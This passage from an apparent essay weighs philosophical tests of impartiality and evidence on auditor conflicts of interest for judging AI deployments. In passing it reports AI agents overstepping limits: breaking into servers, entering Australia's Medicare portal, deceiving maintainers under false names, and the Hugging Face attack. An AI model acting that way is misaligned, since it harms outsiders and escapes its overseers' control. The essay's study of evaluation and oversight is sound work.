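| Firth's ideal observer (1952) | Every non-moral fact, and what each experience feels like | Particular interests and passions | The definition doesn't specify |
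| Harsanyi's chooser (1955) | What each person gains or loses, on a common scale | Which of these people they are | Everyone in the population, equally |
| Rawls's parties in the original position (1971) | General facts about society | Their own place, talents and aims, and the odds of ending up in any position | Members of one society, with special attention to the worst-off |
| Someone applying Scanlon's test (1998) | The burden that each possible rule puts on a person in each position | Totals across people, except to break ties | Each person, one at a time |

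### A fair onlooker

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, the philosopher and economist Adam Smith compares selfishness to an optical illusion. From his desk, distant mountains looked smaller than his room, and he could compare their real sizes only by imagining himself somewhere else. Smith argues that people have to correct their view of their own interests in the same way, by looking at a conflict "with the eyes of a third person" who has no particular connection with either side.

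Adam Smith imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man expresses his sorrow and then sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet Smith is sure that the man would never sacrifice a hundred million strangers to save the finger. His conscience corrects his conduct even though his feelings still favor himself. In the earlier model of a judge with a personal stake, someone can feel with a very high k and still judge with a k close to zero.

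Smith thought it sensible to take little interest in people "whom we can neither serve nor hurt", such as the inhabitants of the moon. In 1759 most people could do almost as little to help or harm most foreigners. But a company whose agent can break into a server in Australia can hurt Australians, so it can't ignore them for this reason.

Smith held that nobody may injure another person for their own benefit, even if the benefit is much greater than the injury, so his spectator doesn't simply add up gains and losses. A poor man may not steal from a rich one, for example, however much more he needs the money. On a strict reading, this rule would forbid the deployment in the million-person example even if the losses were small. But a thief means to take the money, whereas a developer may release a useful product that criminals then misuse. Smith's rule gives outsiders a strong claim against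 the developer, but it doesn't settle how much care the developer owes them.

The American philosopher Roderick Firth removed the onlooker's human limits. According to a summary on EPFL's website, his ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine every experience, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. On this theory, an act is right if such an observer would approve of it. Among these thinkers, only Firth describes a judge who has no stake, and no human could qualify.

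Firth's definition also doesn't settle what the verdict on the example should be. An observer who felt all 10,000 losses and all 990,000 gains might add them up, or might care mostly about the people who were ruined. The philosopher John Rawls noticed this gap. According to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Rawls thought that a perfectly rational onlooker might well accept Rawls's own principles, while one moved by sympathy would maximise total satisfaction. Firth's list is more useful for finding faults in a verdict. A judge may have lacked the facts, failed to imagine what a week without computers does to a hospital ward, or contradicted their own ruling in a similar case.

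### Choosing without knowing who you are

The economist John Harsanyi gave the onlooker a method of calculation. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), he built the welfare of a society out of the welfare of its individual members. His best-known argument for doing so asks which situation you would choose if you had an equal chance of being any person in it. You can then be as selfish as you like, because you don't know whose interests to favour. If u₁ is what the first person gains or loses, u₂ what the second does, and so on for N people, a rational chooser goes by the average:

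(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N

In the million-person example, the chooser has a 20 per cent chance of being a customer, a 79 per cent chance of being an outsider who gains, and a 1 per cent chance of being one who loses:

0.20 × 10 + 0.79 × 1 − 0.01 × 400 = −1.21

Harsanyi's judge therefore rejects the deployment. If each of the 10,000 losers lost 200 units instead of 400, the average would be +0.79 and the total +790,000, so the same judge would approve, even though those people would get nothing in return for their loss.

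That approval may not hold, because the units have to measure how much a gain or loss matters to the person, and money is only a rough guide to this. A family that loses its savings usually suffers more per dollar than a customer benefits from a slightly cheaper service. In the halved version, gains average 2.79 units per person and losses average 2. If those units are money, Harsanyi's judge also rejects this version when losing a unit hurts a victim more than about 1.4 times as much as gaining one helps a winner. Harsanyi accepted that the judge needs a lot of information about people to make such comparisons objectively. Without it, the weight given to each gain or loss depends on the judge's own values.

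Rawls used a similar kind of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but came to a different conclusion. He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents and aims. Unlike Harsanyi, he didn't let them assume an equal chance of being anyone. They can't calculate an average without odds, so they have reason to look at the worst position they might end up in. Rawls thought they would secure equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and would accept economic inequalities only if these did the most for the least advantaged.

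A Rawlsian judge has to know who was poor before the deployment, which neither the table of gains and losses nor any test of the model can show. If all million people start with the same amount, the losers end up at the bottom, and the judge rejects the deployment whether they lose 400 units or 200. But if the 10,000 losers start with 5,000 units each and everyone else starts with 1,000, the judge could approve a loss of 200, because the losers would still have 4,800 and the people at the bottom would have gained at least one unit.

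Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions, not for product launches, so asking which general rule about launches people would choose is closer to his purpose. Thinking about a general rule weakens a common defence of harmful products, that gains and losses even out over time, because repeated launches widen the gap between outsiders and customers unless the outsiders become customers themselves. In the halved version, the 800,000 outsiders together lose 1,210,000 units, or about 1.5 each on average, while each customer gains 10. After a hundred such launches, the average outsider would have lost about 151 units and each customer would have gained 1,000.

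Absolute priority for the worst-off is hard to defend too. A strict version of the rule would forbid a deployment in which the poorest person in the population lost one unit and everyone else gained a thousand.

### Complaints that can't be pooled

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks what people could say to one another in defence of a rule, an approach known as contractualism. Under his 1998 test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed and unforced agreement.

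Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two restrictions on what counts as reasonable. Each complaint has to come from one person's position, so people can't combine their complaints. And you can't reasonably reject a rule because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Suppose that killing Bob would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him is wrong because his complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs, and they can't combine them.

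In the example, a loser can complain of losing 400 units, or 200 in the halved version. The strongest complaint against blocking the system comes from a customer who would miss out on a gain of 10. Both versions therefore seem to fail Scanlon's test, as does the version with only 700 losers, in which total gains are ten times total losses.

The number of people affected matters when the burdens are of a similar kind. Endörfer considers the rule that lets ambulances break the speed limit. Suppose this rule will lead to one death and abolishing it will lead to two. The strongest complaint on each side is death, so the second person an ambulance would have saved can break the tie. Not every contractualist accepts this argument, but by the same reasoning, an AI system that caused one death and prevented two might pass, while a system that caused one death and made travel bookings cheaper would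 fail.

### Fair to the customers and still wrong

A judge who considers only the developer's customers will approve the deployment under any of these tests, because every customer gains the same 10 units. That judge has treated the customers impartially and done the arithmetic correctly.

Sen calls this kind of fairness closed impartiality because it applies only among the members of a group. Open impartiality also takes account of people outside the group, near or far. A judge can consider these outsiders' interests and views whether or not they vote, so open impartiality differs from the all-affected principle, which gives people a say in the decision.

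A closed group can be much larger than a customer base. When we divided the example by country, the average resident of the developer's country gained about 1.5 units, while the average person elsewhere lost about 3. Harsanyi's judge would approve the system if they might be any resident of that country, but reject it if they might be anyone in the world. A judge who looked for the strongest complaint would reject it even if they considered only residents, because 4,000 of the 10,000 losers live there. If all 10,000 lived abroad, that judge would overlook them too.

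Rawls's original position is closed in this sense, because its members all belong to one society. He later added a second original position in which representatives of different peoples agree on how to treat one another. Sen objects that much of what happens across borders isn't one people acting on another. Multinational companies, for example, choose where to register and pay tax to suit their business. When OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, the United States was not acting on Australia in any ordinary sense. If two governments negotiated over such incidents, they might not mention a small clinic that had lost its records.

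Sen also thinks outsiders can improve a judgment that doesn't affect them. He suggests that Plato and Aristotle accepted the Athenian practice of killing unwanted infants partly because they didn't know of societies that managed well without it. People who share a blind spot can be fair to one another and still never discover it. A Kenyan evaluator might therefore be useful on an American panel even if nobody expects the model to harm Kenyans.

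*Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) disputes the criticism of Rawls and argues that his theory has plenty of room for the demands of open impartiality. Smith's imagined onlooker has a weakness too, because a Californian may imagine a Kenyan who reasons like a Californian. Sen's answer is to listen to real people from elsewhere. They don't have to act as arbitrators, and he doesn't expect them to agree on everything. People can often agree that one arrangement is unjust without agreeing on the perfect one.

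### A small chance of a great harm

Before a deployment, nobody may know which outsiders will lose. Contractualists disagree about whether this uncertainty should weaken the victims' complaint.

Endörfer uses the example of aeroplanes that occasionally drop debris. For simplicity, passengers get all the benefit and the people under the flight paths bear only the risk. Ten million people live there, and each has a one in a million chance of serious injury over a lifetime. One victim is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm.

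Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects before anybody gets hurt. Jeb can then complain only of a tiny risk, which weighs less than a passenger's loss if flying were banned, so they permit air travel. Ex post contractualists consider how people can be expected to end up. Somebody will almost certainly lose an arm, so they count that loss in full, even though nobody knows yet whose it will be. They would ban the flights unless the victims received enough compensation.

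Applied to the million-person example, the different tests give these verdicts, if any outsider might turn out to be a loser and nobody receives compensation:

| Test | 10,000 people lose 400 each | 10,000 lose 200 each | 700 lose 400 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain (Harsanyi) | −1.21: reject | +0.79: approve | +2.52: approve |
| Worst-placed person, if everyone starts equal | Reject | Reject | Reject |
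| Strongest complaint, ex post | 400 against 10: reject | 200 against 10: reject | 400 against 10: reject |
| Strongest complaint, ex ante | 4.0 against 10: approve | 1.5 against 10: approve | Every outsider expects to gain: approve |

Even the original deployment passes the ex ante test, though Harsanyi's judge rejects it. Because the outsiders can't pool their complaints, one customer's 10 units outweigh any one outsider's expected loss of about 4. The same rule kept the slight discomfort of ten million people from outweighing Bob's complaint, but here it works against many people who each face a small expected loss.

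The ex ante test also gives a developer that wants approval a reason not to pay for research into who will be harmed. Suppose an evaluator discovers that all 10,000 victims will be among the 20,000 staff of hospitals with old computers. Each staff member now has an even chance of losing 400 units, an expected loss of about 200, so the test rejects the deployment even though the number of victims and the size of their losses haven't changed.

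*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discusses a more disturbing case. A dangerous substance will escape over either Florida, where a resident named Bob Johnson will certainly lose his leg, or California, where each of forty million people will face a small risk of death and exactly one will die. A judge who compares each person's prospects will still choose California, because losing a leg is worse than a one in forty million chance of dying, and will therefore let one person die to save another's leg.

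Ex post contractualism avoids this result but has trouble with catastrophes. Endörfer counts a harm in full only if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. Suppose one AI system is certain to kill one person in a population of a million, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the whole population. The second system causes 1,000 deaths on average, but because it will probably kill nobody, an ex post judge may discount the possible deaths by their probability while counting the first system's single death in full. The judge could then forbid the first system and permit the second. An ex ante judge gets this comparison right, since the second system exposes each person to a thousand times the risk of death.

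A sensible threshold for AI would probably limit both the risk to each person and the expected number of victims. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* doubts that ex ante contractualism helps with more than a few stylised cases that rarely occur outside philosophy. The million-person example is similarly stylised, since its customers bear no risk and everybody can measure the losses. Real evaluators would face customers who are also potential victims, and probabilities they can't estimate well.

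### Compensation and consent

Compensating the victims can make the tests agree. In the halved version, full compensation costs 2,000,000 units, which is what the customers gain. If each of the 790,000 lucky outsiders contributed half a unit, each customer could keep about 2 units. Nobody, including the worst-placed person, would then end up worse off than before, and nobody would have a serious complaint. Harsanyi's judge approves the halved version whether or not anybody pays, but a judge who looks at the worst-placed person, or at the strongest complaint after the harm, approves it only if the victims actually receive the money.

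The original version fails even then, because its victims lose 4,000,000 units and everyone else gains only 2,790,000. Endörfer points out that the people who would have to pay can also reject a rule if it costs them too much. A judge should still ask whether the developer has a better option before ruling out the product. The safeguard described earlier, for example, would leave enough to compensate everyone it didn't protect.

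The timing of the payment matters too. Suppose 500,000 dollars would fully compensate Jeb for his injury. His one in a million risk is then worth 50 cents, and from an ex ante perspective, paying everybody 50 cents in advance is as good as paying the victims 500,000 dollars afterwards. If the advance payment rose to a dollar, a risk-neutral person would prefer it. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he had lost his arm, that a dollar had settled the matter.

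In the original million-person example, paying every outsider 5 units in advance would cost 4,000,000, the same as full compensation afterwards. But each victim would have only 5 units toward a loss of 400. Free access to a chatbot or a small annual dividend from AI profits would be a payment of this kind, and would be a poor way to settle claims for harm, though it might be a fair way to share benefits.

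One reply is that people dislike risk and would insist on compensation afterwards. Endörfer answers that a large enough payment in advance, say $10,000, would change their minds. Another reply is that we would owe Jeb help anyway, because we owe it to anyone in serious trouble. If that help were worth $500,000, ex post contractualists could permit air travel too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage. If it were only a lift to hospital, Jeb would end up much worse off than necessary.

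It also matters whether Jeb agreed to the deal. Someone who knows the risk and freely takes $10,000 in advance has less to complain about than someone whose government or judge decided that a rational person would have taken it. Outsiders to the AI market are normally in the second position, because nobody makes them an offer. Under theories like those of Rawls and Scanlon, a judge considers what people could accept, which is the best a judge can do when asking everyone is impossible. But the judge shouldn't treat this as actual consent.

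Some conduct is wrong even if the victims are fully compensated. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once and pay for any injury. The stranger can reject this rule both because of the injury and because of how it lets others treat them. A developer that knowingly let its agents deceive open-source maintainers under false names might face a similar objection, even if it paid for all the damage. The objection is weaker against a developer that took reasonable care but whose product a criminal misused.

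### Whose view passes for neutral

The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued in her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference* that it is a mistake to ask judges to rise above their own point of view. *O ideal da imparcialidade e o público cívico* (Young, 2012), a Portuguese translation of the chapter on impartiality, opens with an image of judges behind a table that keeps them at a distance from both parties. Young believed that nobody can judge from such a distance, because everyone reasons from particular experiences and attachments. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, quotes her as calling the ideal of impartiality "an impossibility, a fiction".

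Young also thought this fiction helps people who already have power. If a dominant group's view passes for the neutral one, everyone else's objections look like special pleading. Officials who claim to have weighed all the interests themselves can say they do not need to consult anyone.

An evaluator's standpoint can be hidden in how they measure harm. Suppose an evaluator in San Francisco values every harm by lost income. Somebody who earns 2,000 dollars a year and loses half of it counts for 1,000 dollars, while somebody who earns 60,000 and loses a month's pay counts for 5,000. The evaluator has applied the same rule to both and has no stake in either, but the method counts the first loss as five times smaller when it is probably far more serious. The "400 units" in the million-person example would hide a similar choice.

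The best reply to Young is that her complaint depends on the ideal of impartiality she rejects. Measuring harm by lost income is unfair because it gives poorer people's interests less weight than they are due. If there were no such thing as due weight, a judge would have no more reason to accept this objection than to accept the developer's demands.

Her argument is stronger against people who claim to have become impartial on their own. Altman, for example, may sincerely believe that AI's benefits to the world outweigh the "bad things" he wants the world to accept, but he has looked at them from the position of someone who runs an AI company. Smith and Sen allow a judge to have a position, but want judges to check their view against the views of people in other positions.

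Young's remedy was to let oppressed groups represent themselves and veto policies that directly affect them. This would make them much harder to overlook. But somebody would have to decide which groups qualify and whether one group's veto harms everyone else too much, and those decisions require weighing everyone's interests again.

### What this means for choosing judges

Under Smith's theory, affected people can be among the judges if they can defend their verdict to someone who doesn't share their stake. A hospital association might have to justify a veto to patients who would benefit from the system, and a developer might have to justify a launch to the hospitals.

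Firth's observer suggests some checks that ordinary evaluators could pass or fail. Evaluators need access to the evidence and a chance to hear from victims. Whoever appoints them could also test their consistency by giving them two versions of the same case that differ only in whether the losses fall at home or abroad. An evaluator who approved only the version that hurt foreigners would have to explain why.

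For Harsanyi, a judge most needs to be able to estimate how many people gain and lose, and how much it matters to them. Statisticians and economists would do this better than most. A striking story from one victim shouldn't sway them more than the same loss suffered by someone unknown. Scanlon's approach requires a judge to hear such a story, because the strongest complaint belongs to a single person. A panel could appoint an advocate to find that complaint before every launch and make the developer answer it.

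Unlike the parties in Rawls's thought experiment, real judges can't forget their nationality or savings. But a legislature or an assembly can set the threshold before anyone knows which company will want to exceed it, which makes it harder to tailor the rule to a favoured company. It could also require a report on how a deployment affects the poorest people, including those abroad, whom Rawls's first version of the thought experiment left out. Sen's argument supports including foreign members on any panel, and Young's supports letting exposed groups choose their own members instead of having an official speak for them.

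Whoever chooses the judges will influence the verdict, even if all the candidates are honest and unbiased, because they may apply different tests. In the version where 10,000 people lose 200 units each without compensation, an economist who averages gains and losses will approve, while a patients' advocate who looks for the strongest complaint may reject. A legislature or an assembly should therefore choose and publish the test before appointing people to apply it.

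## What the evidence shows about who pays and chooses the evaluator

Publishing the test in advance protects outsiders only if evaluators report what they find. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can replace one whose findings it dislikes, and this may well affect the next report. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because nobody knows an AI model's true risk, so nobody can measure how far a report departs from it. The best evidence comes from factories in India, where researchers could check the auditors' figures for themselves.

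### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

People downstream of a textile mill are outsiders too. They may never buy its cloth, but they suffer if an auditor understates how much the mill pollutes the river.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who measures its pollution in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

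*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment the researchers ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund raised for the study |
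| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just under the limit, because it will pass without looking suspiciously low.

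Under the old rules, about 29 in every 100 readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut this to about 5.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. The false reports therefore can't all have come from a few dishonest firms that the new rules kept out.

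About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were real.

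The plants that polluted most had the most to lose from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent when a plant was only slightly over the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They expected each measure's effect to depend on the others. A plant can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checks the readings. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor even with some checking. Auditors could also take a higher fee and still misreport. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of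 hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new rules. Bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year, when reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but there was no separate control group for them, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditing firms that the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised they might be checked there too.

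The Gujarat auditors most resemble private verifiers whom AI developers choose and pay. But a second laboratory can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later, whereas no instrument can measure the true chance that a model will help criminals shut down a hospital. An AI evaluator can therefore favour a client without inventing anything, by choosing the milder of two defensible readings of the evidence. In most countries, no regulator would cut off a developer's electricity after a bad report, so honest evaluation might also change behaviour less than it did in Gujarat.

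### Accountants, rating agencies and drug companies

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argued in 2006 that conflicts of interest usually affect accountants gradually and without their noticing. An accountant who gives a client the benefit of the doubt on a small matter finds it harder to object to the next one.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment in 2002 in which 139 professional auditors judged several sets of ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 per cent more likely to accept its accounts than those who imagined working for someone else. Ambiguous accounts are a good analogy for ambiguous AI test results. The experiment shows that imagining a client can affect judgment, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a large contract, because nobody's income depended on the answers.

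Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared ratings from the early 1970s, when Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After it too began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had the most to gain from a generous rating.

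Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Kalkar and colleagues also recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get a top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency would go to another. A US Senate inquiry later found that agencies had downgraded more than 90 per cent of the top-rated subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk. The banks' payments can't account for all of these errors, because the agencies also had poor models and misjudged house prices.

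Ratings closely resemble AI evaluations in that both forecast rare disasters. But investors lose money when a rating is wrong, so they have a reason to pay for a better one. Outsiders have no such reason until they know that a system may harm them, and many couldn't afford to pay even then.

Drug trials suggest that a sponsor can influence the findings even when the trial is well run. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared trials by their source of funding. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual signs of a badly run trial didn't explain the difference. A sponsor can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, much as a developer can get one by asking an evaluator a narrow question.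 Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs that they already expect to work, which could explain part of the difference.

Sponsors can also leave bad results unpublished. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared published trials of antidepressants with the records of the American drug regulator. About 94 per cent of the published trials appeared positive, but the regulator judged only 51 per cent of all registered trials positive.

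### Evaluators who take no fees

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying mainly on donations. Its supporters include charitable foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled charitable funds and the British government's AISI. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

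METR's policy is stricter than that of some other research bodies. Epoch AI's *Support us*, for example, says that Epoch gets most of its money from grants and donations but also some from large AI companies such as Google. Epoch mainly studies trends in AI, though, so it has fewer occasions to judge a particular company's safety.

AI companies give METR a large number of free tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models. METR doesn't say how much the tokens are worth, but if the companies stopped providing them, it would have to pay for them or do less research.

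The Hugging Face investigation shows that a developer can help decide what an investigation covers even when it doesn't pay for it. OpenAI didn't pay the investigators, but Fortune reports that it had asked METR to look into the attack. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation*, the two sides agreed that the investigators wouldn't assess the safeguards, the extent of the breach, OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans to prevent another attack. The investigators may have been entirely honest about the agents' behaviour, but someone at Hugging Face might have cared more about the questions they left out.

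### Shared donors, staff and outlook

Bak-Coleman argues that donations don't make evaluators independent either. In a November 2026 post, he traces links between AI companies, the members of the AI Evaluator Forum and charities associated with effective altruism. That movement seeks the most effective ways to do good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities, which fund the evaluators. Staff move between all three. The head of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy, a charity whose pooled funds also support METR.

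He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator was a charity called "Cleaner Futures". The question is fair because, under METR's own conflicts policy, the test is whether full disclosure would materially reduce a reasonable outsider's trust. But he doesn't show that these ties changed a finding. He says his argument is about the structure and how it looks, not anyone's intentions.

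METR had already answered part of this charge in its published policies. It refuses the companies' money and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has also explained that its staff resemble the developers' own because safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how companies train their models. METR therefore needs people who might otherwise work at those companies, and competes with them to hire. This is a good reason to employ some former insiders, but it doesn't justify a staff made up mostly of them or address the shared donors.

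Shared staff are probably less of a danger than fees, since a former employee who has sold their shares gains nothing from a launch. But former employees who hope to be rehired would still need a cooling-off period.

### A bias that can point either way

Evaluators with no financial interest can still have strong beliefs about AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, itself a Forum member, that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. This could create an ideological "monoculture".

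People usually worry that such evaluators will be lenient. Someone who believes that AI will soon cure most diseases, or that a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones, may excuse a few break-ins. But an evaluator who expects AI to end humanity may read an ambiguous log as evidence of a plot. Donors can add to this second bias, because a charity that works to prevent AI catastrophes may find it easier to raise money after an alarming report.

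One of the Hugging Face investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". The post says this was a personal view. Anybody might be alarmed after reading what those agents did, so the remark isn't evidence of bias. But readers who think talk of extinction is foolish will trust the next report less, and those who share the alarm may check it less carefully.

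An evaluator who overstates risk can also stop a worthwhile deployment. In the version of the million-person example with uncertain harm, this would happen if the evaluator put a 65 per cent risk at 75 per cent.

Hiring more evaluators doesn't help much if they all share an outlook. Suppose each evaluator's estimate contains a shared error of typical size s and a personal error of typical size e. If the two are unrelated, the average of n evaluators' estimates has a typical error of

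√(s² + e²/n)

If the error that evaluators share and each evaluator's personal error are both 10 percentage points, one evaluator is typically off by about 14 points and the average of ten by about 10.5. The average of a thousand would still be off by about 10, because averaging removes only the personal errors.

Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have opinions, and they want safeguards like those in forensic science, including tests hidden among an examiner's ordinary cases. An AI version could mix logs from a model trained to misbehave with logs from a harmless one. The results would suggest whether an evaluator is too lenient and misses faults, or too alarmed and reports faults that aren't there. Recruiting people who disagree about AI, and having each side check the other's reasoning, would also reduce the error that evaluators share.

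### Whether evaluation mainly helps the companies

Some campaigners against superintelligence think that even honest evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that developers should have to show that their work is safe, whereas evaluation lets the work continue until somebody else shows that it is dangerous. They also say that developers get expert testing, often paid for by a charity, and a reputation for openness, while talented people spend their time on tests instead of campaigning for laws.

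METR's early work was confidential, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR asked people not to describe its pilots as audits of GPT-4 or Claude.

The Hugging Face investigators could publish, which is a big improvement, but OpenAI also used their work in its own report. They refused payment, which protected their independence but meant that other people's donations funded work useful to OpenAI. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for allowing an independent investigation.

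Defenders of evaluation reply that a law requiring outside tests is useless if nobody can carry them out. The EU and Illinois now have such laws, and their evaluators will probably rely on methods that voluntary work helped develop. The evidence from Gujarat gives some support to both sides. Accurate audits led to less pollution there, but the state's regulator could shut a factory down. The campaigners have a stronger case if a developer can launch despite a bad report.

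### Comparing the remedies

The usual remedies have uneven evidence behind them.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package | Companies can abandon a voluntary fund |
| Random assignment | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package | There may be only one or two qualified evaluators |
| Rotation | Weak; Gujarat's old rules had a three-year limit and false reports were common | The company may choose the replacement |
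| Public money | Indirect; drug trials without industry sponsors are less favourable | A government may favour its own developers |
| Right to publish | Strong evidence from antidepressants that sponsors' choices distort the record | An evaluator can publish only what it was able to see |
| Audit of the auditors | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package, with some evidence of a separate effect | AI tests are harder to repeat than pollution readings |

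In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a pooled fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company.

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory, which seems wiser. They point to Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board and can't take it back, but the board still depends on Meta to add more. American law requires listed companies to fund the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies to help pay for the review of their medicines. Neither law lets a company withhold money because it dislikes a decision.

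If a fund lets the developer pick its evaluator from a list, evaluators would still have an incentive to be lenient, because lenient ones would get more work. Kalkar and colleagues would let a developer object to an evaluator only for a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications. They would assign work by rotation or competitive selection among qualified bodies. This is probably more practical than Gujarat's lottery, because a biologist can't easily replace a specialist in cyberattacks. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where it takes time to learn a client's business.

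Evaluators also need protection after the work begins. Koivula and Tlaie want a safe channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliate. Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with no extra pay for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Paying evaluators more for each fault they find would reward false alarms.

Auditing the auditors may be the most valuable addition, since it can catch errors whatever their cause. Suppose an evaluator gains G by pleasing a developer, a checker repeats a fraction q of its evaluations, each repeat exposes a false report with probability d, and exposure costs the evaluator L. A deliberate false report doesn't pay if

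q × d × L > G

If 20 per cent of reports are checked, as in Gujarat, and a check always exposes a false report, an evaluator's loss from being caught has to be more than five times its gain from lying. If repeating an AI test exposes only half of the false reports checked, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain. Losing a licence might cost an evaluator that much, but refunding one fee wouldn't. Penalties won't deter someone who is biased without knowing it, so the checker should also tell evaluators which way their errors tend to go.

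A single disagreement between two evaluators proves little, because an honest evaluator can easily miss a rare fault in a limited number of tests, and a second may then find it. A checker therefore has to examine many reports to see whether the errors mostly favour the client, as they did in Gujarat. The checker also needs access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced by the time of the check.

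### Harms that aren't on the list

The Gujarat auditors measured a standard list of pollutants. If a mill had released a poison that wasn't on the list, an honest auditor could have filed an accurate report without mentioning it. Some smaller dye works didn't need an audit. Even among the plants in the experiment, about three in ten filed no report in a typical year, and changing who paid the auditor didn't clearly change that share.

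AI evaluators also work from lists of harms, often limited to catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a system like this can look formally independent "while conducting evaluation largely on developers' terms". Even if a fund paid METR generously, assigned it to developers by lottery and had another team repeat its tests, METR would still have no reason to count families who lost their savings to fraud.

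Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which risks and uses need an evaluation, and want a fund to pay for it. Evaluators could then study ordinary harms without first finding a developer or donor who cared about them. But if the lawmakers are in California, a hospital in Nairobi still depends on them to include the risks it faces.
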